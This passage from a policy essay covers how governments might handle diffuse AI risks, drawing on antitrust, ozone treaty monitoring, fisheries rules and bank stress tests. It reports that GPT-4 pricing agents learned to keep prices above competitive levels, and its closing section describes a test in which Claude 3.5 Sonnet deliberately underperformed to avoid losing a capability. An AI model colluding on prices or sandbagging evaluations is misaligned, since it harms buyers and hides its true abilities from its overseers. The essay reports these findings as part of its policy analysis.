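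**Automatic pauses.** Bailey called for an AI "kill switch" in September 2026 (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). Breeden had already said that the Bank of England was considering one that could stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown. In the same speech, Seers reported, she called it unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. An automatic stop avoids that problem, but the recovery from the flash crash depended on other traders who thought the price was too low. If most traders use similar models, they may return from the pause with the same opinion. The pause would also have to cover every major provider, or users would switch to one that was still running, much as traders could move orders away from the New York Stock Exchange. Stopping agents halfway through a task could also do harm, for example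 if they had sold one asset but not yet bought another.

**Reserve capacity.** The closest equivalent of bank capital is a spare system that can take over. The Bank of England is considering whether one bank should be able to run another's basic services in an emergency. AI providers would need spare computing power to do the same. If three equal providers each use 80% of their capacity and one fails, the other two have room for only half of its customers. Spare capacity is rarely needed but costs money every day, so a provider that keeps it will have higher costs than its rivals unless a rule requires them all to keep it. The spare system must also differ enough from the failed one not to share its fault, which the study of 350 models suggests is hard to arrange. Rules for banks alone could also push the riskier uses elsewhere. Barr said in 2025 that firms outside banking might adopt AI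 more boldly, InvestmentNews reported.

**Pooled compensation.** Deposit insurance is partly a fund that banks pay into to cover each other's failures, and nuclear power has a similar arrangement. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, proposes the nuclear arrangement as one model for AI harms that cross borders. Under the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a reactor's owner buys private insurance, and a second layer of money, originally provided by the government and now by the industry, covers damage above that amount. After a serious accident at any reactor, the owner of every reactor can owe up to about $158 million, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Victims of a major accident don't have to prove that anyone was careless. A similar rule would help with AI, where it is often hard to tell which company caused the harm.

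Such a pool gives each company a reason to care about its competitors' safety, which is unusual in a race, but it also weakens the company's own reason to be careful. If five AI developers shared all costs equally, a careless one would pay for only a fifth of the damage it caused, the same arithmetic as in the automation game. To correct this, contributions would have to rise with each developer's risk, which nobody can yet measure well.

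Tran is also wary of governments backing the pool. Public backing would leave taxpayers with the losses while AI companies keep their profits, and it might encourage countries to compete by loosening their rules. But a pool without that backing can be far too small. The Japanese government estimates that the 2011 Fukushima disaster cost more than 23 trillion yen, roughly ten times what the American pool could pay.

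## Acting on market structure when no one has agreed to anything: antitrust

Governments trying to protect the climate or fish stocks want competitors to hold back together, whereas antitrust authorities usually want to stop them from doing so. The law punishes sellers who agree to keep prices high. Sellers can also keep prices high just by watching one another, which is called tacit collusion. Buyers still lose money, but there is no agreement for a court to punish, so this is the closest the law comes to a harm without a culprit.

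Byrne and de Roos (2019) traced how tacit coordination developed among gas stations in Perth, Australia, using fifteen years of daily prices. From about 2010, BP raised its prices every Thursday and then cut them by two cents a liter each day. Its rivals learned the pattern and followed it, and profit margins grew. BP's prices were public, and the researchers could explain the coordination without assuming a secret meeting.

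### Why nobody undercuts

Suppose two gas stations face each other across a road and together earn $100 a day at a high price, or $50 each. If one cuts its price by a cent, it takes all the customers and earns nearly $100 that day. The other then matches it, and from the next day both sell at cost and earn nothing. Let $\delta$, the discount factor, be what a dollar of tomorrow's profit is worth today. Keeping the price high pays if

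$$\frac{50}{1-\delta}\ge 100,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta\ge\tfrac12$$

With $\delta=0.6$, the stream of $50 payments is worth $125 and undercutting is a mistake. With $\delta=0.4$ it is worth only $83, so the station undercuts. If there are $n$ firms and the others take $T$ periods to respond, the condition becomes

$$\delta^{T}\ge 1-\frac1n$$

| Firms | Discount factor needed if rivals respond after one period | Slowest response that still keeps prices high when $\delta=0.9$ |
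|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3 periods |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2 periods |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1 period |

Gas stations can respond to a rival's price cut within hours, and a dollar tomorrow is worth almost as much as a dollar today, so impatience rarely keeps their prices down. A larger number of firms and secret discounts matter more. *Antitrust* (Kaplow and Shapiro 2007), a survey of the economics behind the law, also considers whether the threat to punish a firm that cuts prices is credible and how much the firms' products differ.

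Under this condition high prices can last, but the same threat could support many different prices, so the firms still have to settle on one. That is easier if they can talk. Huck, Normann and Oechssler found in 2004 that pairs of players in laboratory markets sometimes colluded without talking, but groups of four or five did not.

### Can a court order a firm to ignore its rivals?

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". In 1962 the legal scholar Donald Turner argued that it could not reach tacit collusion. A firm with only a few rivals has to consider how they will react to its price, just as any sensible business considers its costs. If a court found this illegal, it would have to either set the prices itself or order the firm to set them as if its rivals did not exist, which no manager could do. *Solving the Oligopoly Problem*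 (1996) explains that Turner believed high prices were inevitable in some markets. He preferred to change the markets, and had already proposed a law for breaking up concentrated industries.

Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers chose the high prices. Each seller keeps its price high because it expects the others to do the same, which resembles an offer and its acceptance. He argued that courts could treat this as an agreement, infer it from economic evidence and impose fines, which would give sellers a reason to compete.

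American courts have mostly followed Turner. In one case, the four largest mobile carriers had all raised the price of a single text message to 20 cents within about a year, and a T-Mobile executive had called the company's increase collusive in an email. The carriers still won on appeal in 2015 because the plaintiffs could not show that they had agreed to raise the price. Posner, who wrote the opinion, now stressed how hard it would be for a seller to know how to obey a ban on tacit collusion.

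Louis Kaplow later revived Posner's early position, arguing that buyers lose just as much whether or not the sellers talked to each other, so the law should punish coordinated high prices however firms achieve them. Others would keep the requirement of an agreement but define it as communication between rivals, which at least tells firms what to avoid. Kaplow is right about the harm, but he does not fully answer Turner's objection, because a careful firm with one competitor would have to guess what price a court would later consider independent.

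### Changing the market instead

**Merger control.** A merger from three firms to two lowers the discount factor needed to sustain high prices from 0.67 to 0.50. In the American beer industry, for example, Miller and Coors combined their US businesses in 2008, which left them and Anheuser-Busch with most of the market. Miller and Weinberg (2017) found that both companies' prices then rose abruptly, although Anheuser-Busch had not merged with anyone. They estimated that prices were 6 to 8% higher than if the companies had competed independently.

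John Kwoka pooled studies of several dozen American mergers in 2014 and found that prices rose by about 7% on average. Two economists at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, objected that the sample was small and the studies uneven. All these mergers went ahead, so the results suggest that the authorities were too lenient. They are weaker evidence of how much buyers gained when the authorities blocked other mergers.

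**Break-ups and separation.** In 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies to settle a government lawsuit. Those companies owned the lines that competing long-distance carriers needed to reach their customers, so without them AT&T no longer had a reason or the means to obstruct its rivals. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that American telecommunications patenting rose by nearly a fifth afterward, mostly at companies unconnected with AT&T. The break-up of Standard Oil into 34 companies in 1911 had less effect at first, because the new companies had the same shareholders and largely separate territories. There have been few break-ups to study, so the evidence is limited to a handful of case histories.

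**Interoperability.** Regulators can also require companies to let customers take something with them when they switch, or connect to a competitor's service. American mobile carriers have had to let departing customers keep their phone numbers since 2003. Park (2011) estimated that prices fell by about 1% for light users and nearly 7% for heavy ones. The rule worked because a phone number is simple to transfer. Since 2024, the EU has required WhatsApp to let other messaging services connect to it. This is technically much harder, and few services have connected.

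**Limits on information.** In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete makers actually charged, hoping buyers would shop around. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard found that prices rose by 15 to 20% within a year. Secret discounts had been keeping prices down, and now every producer could see a rival's discount and match it. The evidence comes from one small industry, but it fits the model closely because publication shortened $T$. It also shows that transparency, which helps an agreement on emissions, can harm buyers.

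Under a leniency program, the first member of a cartel to confess escapes punishment. This puts the members in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by confessing before another does. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion in 2016 by exposing a European cartel, while the other members paid €2.9 billion. Miller (2009) examined twenty years of American cases and found that discoveries jumped after the government strengthened its program in 1993, then later fell below their old level. We would expect this pattern if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then deterred new ones, though nobody can count the cartels that remain hidden. Leniency does nothing about tacit collusion, because there is no agreement to confess.

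### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Many sellers now leave pricing to software, which can constantly check and match competitors' prices. Calvano and colleagues (2020) tested whether such programs would learn to collude. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running score of how each one turns out. Two programs sold competing products, each choosing among 15 prices. They stored the last round's prices but could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

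The programs ended up earning 70 to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both returned to high prices within five to seven rounds. This looks like the punishment in the repeated game. Collusion weakened when there were more sellers and when the programs gave less weight to future profits, as the theory predicts.

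The programs took about 850,000 rounds on average to settle down. That would be over 2,300 years if they changed prices once a day, and about eight years if they changed them every five minutes. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that the long training is a practical barrier to using such programs, and that competitors might exploit them. Some economists suspect that high prices in these simulations can come from programs that stop experimenting too soon and never discover that undercutting pays. Buyers would pay more whether the cause was collusion or this failure to learn, but if it was the failure to learn, better programs would bring prices down.

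The best evidence from a real market comes from German gas stations, which have had to report every price change since 2013. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price and how fast it responded to rivals. In the first version of their study, from 2020, margins rose by 9% at adopting stations with competitors nearby but did not rise at those without. In places with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted, but rose by 28% if both did.

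This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped stations understand their customers, since a lone station would have gained too. The increase also took about a year to appear, as it might if the programs were learning. Stations that expected higher margins might have been more eager to buy the software, so the researchers used each brand's overall adoption rate to predict which stations would have it, which reduces the problem but cannot eliminate it.

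High prices may not require punishment. Brown and MacKay have shown that if one seller's software responds to every price cut within the hour and its rival can change prices only once a week, the slower seller learns that undercutting is pointless. Both then charge more than they would if they could change prices equally often.

Language models can arrive at high prices without the long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave pairs of GPT-4 agents the history of prices and sales and let them leave notes for themselves. Over 300 rounds, the agents reached prices well above the competitive level, partly to avoid starting a price war. One set of instructions emphasized long-run profit. Prices were lower under another set, which added that lower prices usually increase sales. The way a company words an instruction could therefore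 raise its prices, even if it doesn't mean to collude.

In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several products to sell divided the market among themselves. But collusion between language models may be fragile outside the laboratory. Keppo and colleagues reported in 2025 that identical agents raised prices 22% above the competitive level, while agents that differed in patience raised them only 10% and agents with different data only 7%. Adding more agents also broke up the collusion. Differences in model size did not, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one.

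### RealPage and the new laws

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued the company, alleging that it trained its software on confidential data from competing landlords and discouraged them from rejecting its recommendations. Landlords could then act on one another's private information without ever speaking to each other. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination through such software added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected apartment. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers put the figure at $70 in late 2024. Both estimates depend on a model of what rents would have been without the software.

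RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025, without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. It may no longer use competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and data used to train its models must be at least a year old. The settlement limits the exchange of information, but landlords can still use the software. Hotels in Las Vegas had won a similar case that August, because the software they shared did not pool their confidential data.

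New York and California passed laws on this kind of software in October 2025. New York bars landlords from using programs that combine several owners' data to recommend rents. California's law covers every industry, and since January 2026 it has barred sellers from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or pressuring others into adopting its prices. It also makes it easier for plaintiffs to get far enough in a lawsuit to demand a company's records. A Connecticut law against rent-setting software also took effect in January 2026. RealPage sued to block the New York law, claiming that its recommendations are protected speech.

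These laws cover a common supplier that connects competitors. They mostly don't cover two sellers whose separate programs learn to match each other's prices, which is what Calvano and colleagues simulated. But Turner's objection is weaker when software sets the prices, because a court could require a company to remove rivals' prices from a program's inputs, whereas it can't order managers to forget them. The drawback is that the program then couldn't match rivals' discounts either. Joseph Harrington has proposed that inspectors test pricing programs in simulated markets and ban those that punish price cuts.

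### Fewer AI developers, or more?

A few companies lead AI development. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88% of what businesses spent on access to language models. This concentration makes a safety agreement easier, for the same reasons that it makes tacit collusion easier.

Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that one developer wins the AI race for good, after which no rival can punish it. The monthly discount factor is then at most 0.9. By the table above, two developers could sustain a slowdown if they detected cheating within six months, and five could do so only if they detected it within two months. An AI race has different payoffs from a price war, so the exact numbers mean little. But the comparison suggests that an agreement among many developers needs much faster inspections than an agreement between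 two.

Merging developers would go further. A single AI developer would have no competitor to race, just as the monopolist in the automation game had no reason to automate too much. It would also have enormous power over customers and governments, and its mistakes would reach everyone at once, as with banks that share a model. Breaking up the leaders would reduce their power but put more teams in the race, which raised the risk of disaster in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Separating cloud computing from AI development might be a better use of antitrust law. It would stop a cloud company from favoring its own models over those of developers who rent its computers, without splitting any AI laboratory.

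Mandatory interoperability could also make customers less dependent on the leading developers. One version would let customers move their conversation history and their agents' settings to another provider, much as they can move a phone number. A more ambitious version would require developers to let outside companies fine-tune their models, so that people could choose an assistant trained to serve them rather than the developer. But the developer would still own the underlying model and could keep its strongest systems to itself. Fine-tuning can also undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. The developer could screen what people did with a model that ran on its own computers, but not if the law required it to hand the model over.

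The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* warns that break-ups, interoperability mandates and data-sharing requirements may have unintended consequences for security. In a race, sharing technology would narrow the leader's advantage, leaving it less room to be cautious. Letting customers take their data to a rival carries less of this risk, because it doesn't make the rival's model more capable.

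### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

Company safety pledges erode partly because no developer wants to slow down alone. Developers could agree to slow down together, but antitrust law may forbid it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. An agreement to pause AI model releases could be one of these.

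Safety may not be a defense to an antitrust claim. In 1978 an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. An AI company could reply that a catastrophe would hurt people who never bought its product, but its lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the customers' losses.

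The antitrust risk of a pause depends on its design. Alaga and Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop work and other developers should pause similar models until they have dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself. The risk is moderate if each company signs a separate contract with an outside auditor who can order a pause. A formal agreement among the companies carries the most legal risk, because the commitments, inspections and penalties that would make it effective would also prove that it exists.

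On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. He asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to let them discuss safety. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly welcomed his proposals the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers sued the companies less than a week later. They argued that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, though they did not object to any company slowing down by itself. As in the text-message case, they have to show that the companies did more than act alike. They have an advantage over the phone customers because the executives were publicly answering a proposal to act together.

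Fear of antitrust law seems to discourage some cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have trained models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that its members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. Companies also have less government guidance than before. According to the American Action Forum, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, partly because the agencies considered them outdated. The agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026 and accepted them until May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026).

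Companies that would rather race can also use antitrust as an excuse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Amodei that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start helping developers become confident in each other's safety. Altman and Amodei can both be right, because sharing test results is much safer legally than agreeing on release dates.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would protect both kinds of cooperation. Companies could share information about risks such as help with weapons, theft by hostile countries and AI that its operators can no longer control. They could also agree to delay developing or releasing a model if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. If sued, the companies would have to prove that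 they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety. The department could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove this, or if the agreement was likely to increase the risks overall.

The Law Reform Institute, whose staff wrote the Just Security article, gave input to the bill's sponsors and considers abuse highly unlikely. The bill's text leaves some room for doubt, because its explicit ban on price-fixing and market division applies to the section on sharing information but not to the section on delays. A company that used a delay to disguise price-fixing would probably fail the purpose test, but even an honest delay keeps older models on sale longer at higher prices. The notices would also be secret, so customers might not know there was an agreement to challenge.

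Critics think any antitrust exemption would shelter a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call AI companies' request for one a ruse. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that he would never agree to an exemption.

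In two antitrust cases, carmakers were accused of using cooperation on pollution to do less about it. In 1969 the Justice Department alleged that the largest American carmakers had used an agreement to share pollution-control patents to delay installing the equipment. The companies settled without admitting the charge. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had reported the cartel. AI developers could likewise agree on a safety standard that suited the slowest of them and then have no reason to exceed it.

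The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). They mostly opposed an exemption and preferred guidance from the agencies. Guidance would be quicker to write and easier to withdraw, but it would not bind state governments or private plaintiffs like the four subscribers. In 2014, the agencies issued reassuring guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed an exemption the following year. That exemption covered sharing information and helping other companies defend themselves, so it is a better precedent for the first half of the AI bill than for agreed delays.

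An American exemption would also protect companies only from American law, while Anthropic wants a pause to include developers in several countries. The Frontier Model Forum estimated that foreign models were four to six months behind American ones, so a slowdown limited to American companies might lose much of its effect within half a year, unless foreign developers depend heavily on distilling American models and slow down too.

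Felstead would prefer that Congress require developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The government, rather than the companies that profit from the timing, would then decide when work could resume. He considers such a law the least likely outcome in the near term.

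## Measuring a diffuse harm and tying action to the measurement

A law that makes AI developers stop at specified capabilities, as Felstead would prefer, requires someone to measure those capabilities, and the developers have a large financial stake in the result. Regulators of chemicals, fishing and banking have long had the same problem.

When many actors each add a little to a harm, an observer can't detect the harm by watching one of them. A factory that uses a few tons of CFC-11 a year to make insulating foam has no noticeable effect on the ozone layer. The harm first appears in a total, such as the amount of a gas in the air, the number of fish in a sea or the debts of a whole banking system. A total doesn't show who contributed to it, but it is hard to fake, because a company that falsifies its own records doesn't change the amount of gas measured in the air.

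Many other measures are easier to fake. Once a rule ties money to a number, people have a reason to change the number instead of the thing it measures. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem, now called Goodhart's law, in a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy.

### How the ozone treaty adjusts its limits

The Montreal Protocol requires its members to review their limits at least every four years, using reports from three panels. These are a panel on the atmosphere, a panel on health and the environment, and the technology panel described earlier. According to the NOAA Chemical Sciences Laboratory, hundreds of scientists contribute to the atmospheric assessment. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line, but they don't do this for the atmospheric assessment.

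Members can then tighten the limit on any substance already in the treaty without ratifying anything. In practice they have decided by consensus, but a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most developing countries could bind everyone. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which each country has to ratify. In 1987 members agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In 1990, after a new assessment, they decided to end it by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

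### The CFC-11 case

The treaty's members were supposed to stop making CFC-11 by 2010. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys about 2% of the gas each year, but old foam and appliances keep leaking it, so its concentration falls by less than 2% a year. The concentration fell by 0.8% a year from 2002 to 2012 but by only 0.5% a year from 2014 to 2018 (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021, *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*).

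The atmosphere held roughly 5.5 million tons of CFC-11, so a difference of 0.3 percentage points means about 16,000 extra tons were entering it each year. The scientists who reported the slowdown in May 2018 estimated 13,000 tons, give or take 5,000.

The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which pointed to a new source in the north. Changing winds or faster leaks from old foam might also have explained part of the slowdown, but Chipperfield and colleagues judged that old products were unlikely to have leaked fast enough.

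Two stations downwind of China, on Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, narrowed the search by recording spikes of CFC-11 whenever polluted air blew past. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) combined these readings with weather models to work out where the air had been. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tons a year, mostly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. That was about 60% of the global increase, give or take 40 percentage points. Nobody has located the rest, partly because few other regions have stations downwind.

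The air samples could show which gas was escaping, roughly how much, and from what region, but not which industry was responsible, as the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* acknowledged. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a nonprofit, investigated the source, and its *Blowing It* (2018) presented evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces were using CFC-11 to make foam. EIA reported that Chinese authorities then found and closed some illegal plants, and that the plastics industry association called on companies to boycott the chemical. EIA's investigation could identify companies, but only the air measurements could show how much they contributed to global emissions.

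Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tons in 2019, or 26%, and eastern China accounted for roughly 60% of the fall. Its emissions dropped to about 5,000 tons, compared with 7,200 a year before the increase began, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021). Enforcement likely caused much of the decline, given its timing and location. The improvement seems to extend to a related gas. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of a successful phase-out there.

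The illegal production went unnoticed for about five years. By 2019 it had caused between 120,000 and 440,000 tons of extra emissions. The range is wide because nobody knows how much CFC-11 old foam still holds. Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that these emissions would delay the ozone layer's global recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years if production did not resume.

### A shrinking network

Scientists have since found a larger discrepancy that governments have not resolved. It involves HFC-23, the by-product that factories once made in excess to earn carbon credits. *Expanding the Watch* (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026) reports that about 14,200 tons of it entered the atmosphere in 2023, but known sources should have produced only 1,600 to 3,700 tons. In November 2026 the treaty's members asked for more analysis and encouraged one another to share data voluntarily. They could not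 agree on new monitoring stations for poorly covered regions, partly because they disputed the arrangements for host countries, the Ozone Secretariat reported.

The network that measures ozone itself is shrinking. The World Meteorological Organization warned in September 2026 that the network was losing ground stations, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Many instruments are old, and a center in Japan that calibrated them for Asia and the southwest Pacific has closed. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day* (2025) had already warned that satellites and balloons might lose funding too.

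Instruments that measure ozone must be carefully calibrated because ozone recovers so slowly. The Montreal Protocol's 2022 assessment estimated that ozone outside the polar regions is recovering by about 0.3% per decade, so an instrument that drifts by 1% can hide thirty years of recovery. Satellites cover more of the planet, but scientists need ground stations to correct them. Monitoring is still needed after a treaty seems to have worked, though it is easy to cut then. CFC-11 emissions began to rise three years after production had supposedly ended.

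### Fishing rules that adjust themselves

Governments still have to negotiate a response to the ozone panels' findings. A harvest control rule sets the response in advance, with a formula that turns the estimated size of a fish stock into a catch limit.

Suppose the fleet in the earlier fishery model may catch 20% of the stock when the stock is estimated at 500 or more. Below 500, the permitted share falls in proportion to the estimate, to 16% at 400 and 12% at 300.

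| Stock | Yearly growth | Change with a fixed catch of 120 | Catch under the rule | Change under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| 400 | 120 | 0 | 64 | +56 |
| 300 | 105 | −15 | 36 | +69 |
| 200 | 80 | −40 | 16 | +64 |

A rule that lowers the catch when a fish stock shrinks lets the stock rebuild, whereas a fixed catch can wipe it out. Fishing companies also accept such a rule more easily before they know when it will reduce their catch. In Canada, ministers chose the cod limit each year, so they could set it well above the scientific advice.

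But the rule still fails if scientists badly overestimate the stock, as they did with the cod. The countries that fish for southern bluefin tuna also had bad data. In 2006 a review of Japanese fish markets suggested that fleets had caught far more than they had reported for about twenty years. The countries adopted an automatic rule in 2011, when the breeding stock was about 5% of its original size, and based it partly on aerial counts of young tuna. By 2023 scientists put the stock at 23%. An earlier quota cut and stricter catch records also contributed to the recovery.

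Scientists now count these tuna partly by their DNA. Each young fish has two parents, so the more adults there are, the less likely a sample is to contain one of them. If researchers test $n_a$ adults and $n_y$ young fish and find $m$ parent-offspring pairs, the number of adults is roughly

$$\frac{2\,n_a\,n_y}{m}$$

If a sample of 5,000 adult and 5,000 juvenile fish contains 25 parent-offspring pairs, the estimated population is 2 million adults. A company can't distort this estimate by underreporting its catch, because the estimate depends on which fish are related.

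### Stress tests

Regulators can't observe how much a bank would lose in a future slump, so they simulate it. They describe a bad scenario, such as high unemployment and falling house prices, and estimate each bank's losses from detailed data on its loans. In 2009 American regulators tested the 19 largest banks this way and found that ten needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital. The government promised to provide it if investors would not. Morgan, Peristiani and Savino later found that investors had mostly known which banks were weak but not how much capital they lacked.

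The Federal Reserve now uses the results to set capital requirements. If a bank's capital falls from 12% to 8.5% of its risk-weighted assets in the simulation, the bank has to keep those 3.5 points, plus an allowance for dividends, on top of its 4.5% minimum. If its capital falls below that total, limits on dividends and bonuses apply automatically.

The test is only as good as its scenario. Europe's 2011 test did not include a default by any European government, probably because its organizers did not want to suggest that one was possible. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia, which held a lot of government debt, passed comfortably in July and needed a rescue in October. Similarly, the Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2022 had short-term interest rates near zero, so it would have missed the problem that destroyed Silicon Valley Bank a year later. (The bank was not yet part of the test anyway.)

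A bank that knows the model behind a stress test can also take on more of the risks the model underestimates. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its models and scenarios for comment, which would make a costly requirement easier to understand and challenge. Barr, the governor who later warned about AI agents, opposed the plan.

### What could be measured for AI

The atmosphere mixes everyone's emissions, so scientists can estimate the world total from a few good stations. AI has no equivalent, and most of the useful data belong to the companies that a rule would restrict.

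| | Public data in 2026 | Who holds the rest |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | Estimates of large training runs and chip sales | Developers, chipmakers and cloud companies |
| **Incidents** | Databases built mainly from news reports | Developers, their customers and some regulators |
| **Speed of capability gains** | Test results, mostly for released models | Developers |
| **Decisions made without people** | Usage samples from a few AI companies | AI companies and the firms that use agents |
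| **Economic influence of people** | Official figures on wages and spending | Tax offices and employers |
| **Cultural influence of people** | Occasional samples of web pages | Online platforms |
| **Political influence of people** | Some governments' lists of their AI systems | Government agencies |

Compute is the easiest of these to count. Developers have to notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. But better algorithms get more from each operation, and a developer can train a capable small model on a larger one's answers, so AI could progress rapidly even if total compute stayed steady.

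A rising number of incidents might only mean that more people use AI or that journalists have become more interested. New reporting laws also make counts harder to compare across years. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, so its figures have no earlier year for comparison. A rate, such as incidents per million tasks, would be more informative, but only the companies know how many tasks their agents perform.

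METR tracks the speed of AI progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. These tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks, so the results may overstate what AI can do in an office. The results can also lag behind the best existing models, because developers keep their strongest models to themselves for a while.

Data on decisions made without people are scarcer. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that in 77% of business use through its API, customers handed Claude a whole task instead of working on it with Claude. One company's customers may not be typical, and counting human approvals can also mislead. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Most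 statistics would also count someone who approves everything unread as a human decision-maker.

The last three rows follow *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work, and that this protection will weaken as AI takes over the work. In the United States, wages and other pay have stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. The paper proposes also measuring AI's share of GDP, the proportion of popular culture that AI creates, and AI's role in courts, policymaking and security. It also suggests tracking how complex laws become, as a sign of whether people can still understand them.

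The economic figures are the best of these, because statistical agencies collect them independently and no AI company can easily alter them. But they could stay steady while people lose influence. Consumer spending would hold up if shareholders spent their dividends, and wages would hold up if the law required people to sign off on decisions they didn't understand. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people remain well off while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. Pay can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as monopoly, so people would argue about the cause of a modest fall before acting on it.

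The cultural and political measures are much weaker. Graphite, a marketing firm, estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of new web articles, but that people wrote 86% of those that ranked in Google's search results. The estimates rely on detection software that makes mistakes, and the amount published is a poor guide to what people read. US agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, but the list leaves out the intelligence agencies. Counting uses also gives a chatbot for booking meeting rooms the same weight as a system that helps decide who gets benefits. The complexity of tax codes is difficult to attribute to AI because they were hard to understand long before it.

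Expert panels could help interpret such data. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025, and Yoshua Bengio chairs a separate international report on AI safety. Neither is tied to a treaty with limits that governments could tighten in response to its findings.

### Capability thresholds

Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks are the closest thing AI has to a harvest rule. If a test shows that a model can, say, help make biological weapons, its developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear triggers and firm commitments. It also lists several weaknesses. False alarms make a trigger less credible and create pressure to relax it, while missed warnings let harm build up. Without steady funding, the measurements become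 occasional check-ins. The triggers also cover one company's models and one type of danger at a time, so they could miss a harm that spreads from one area to another.

Unlike fish, an AI model may also detect that it is being measured and change its behavior. In 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test, along with a document stating that a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove its arithmetic skills. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. The setup was artificial, and the document spelled out the consequences. But a capability threshold creates the same incentive, and a model might learn about thresholds from its training data.

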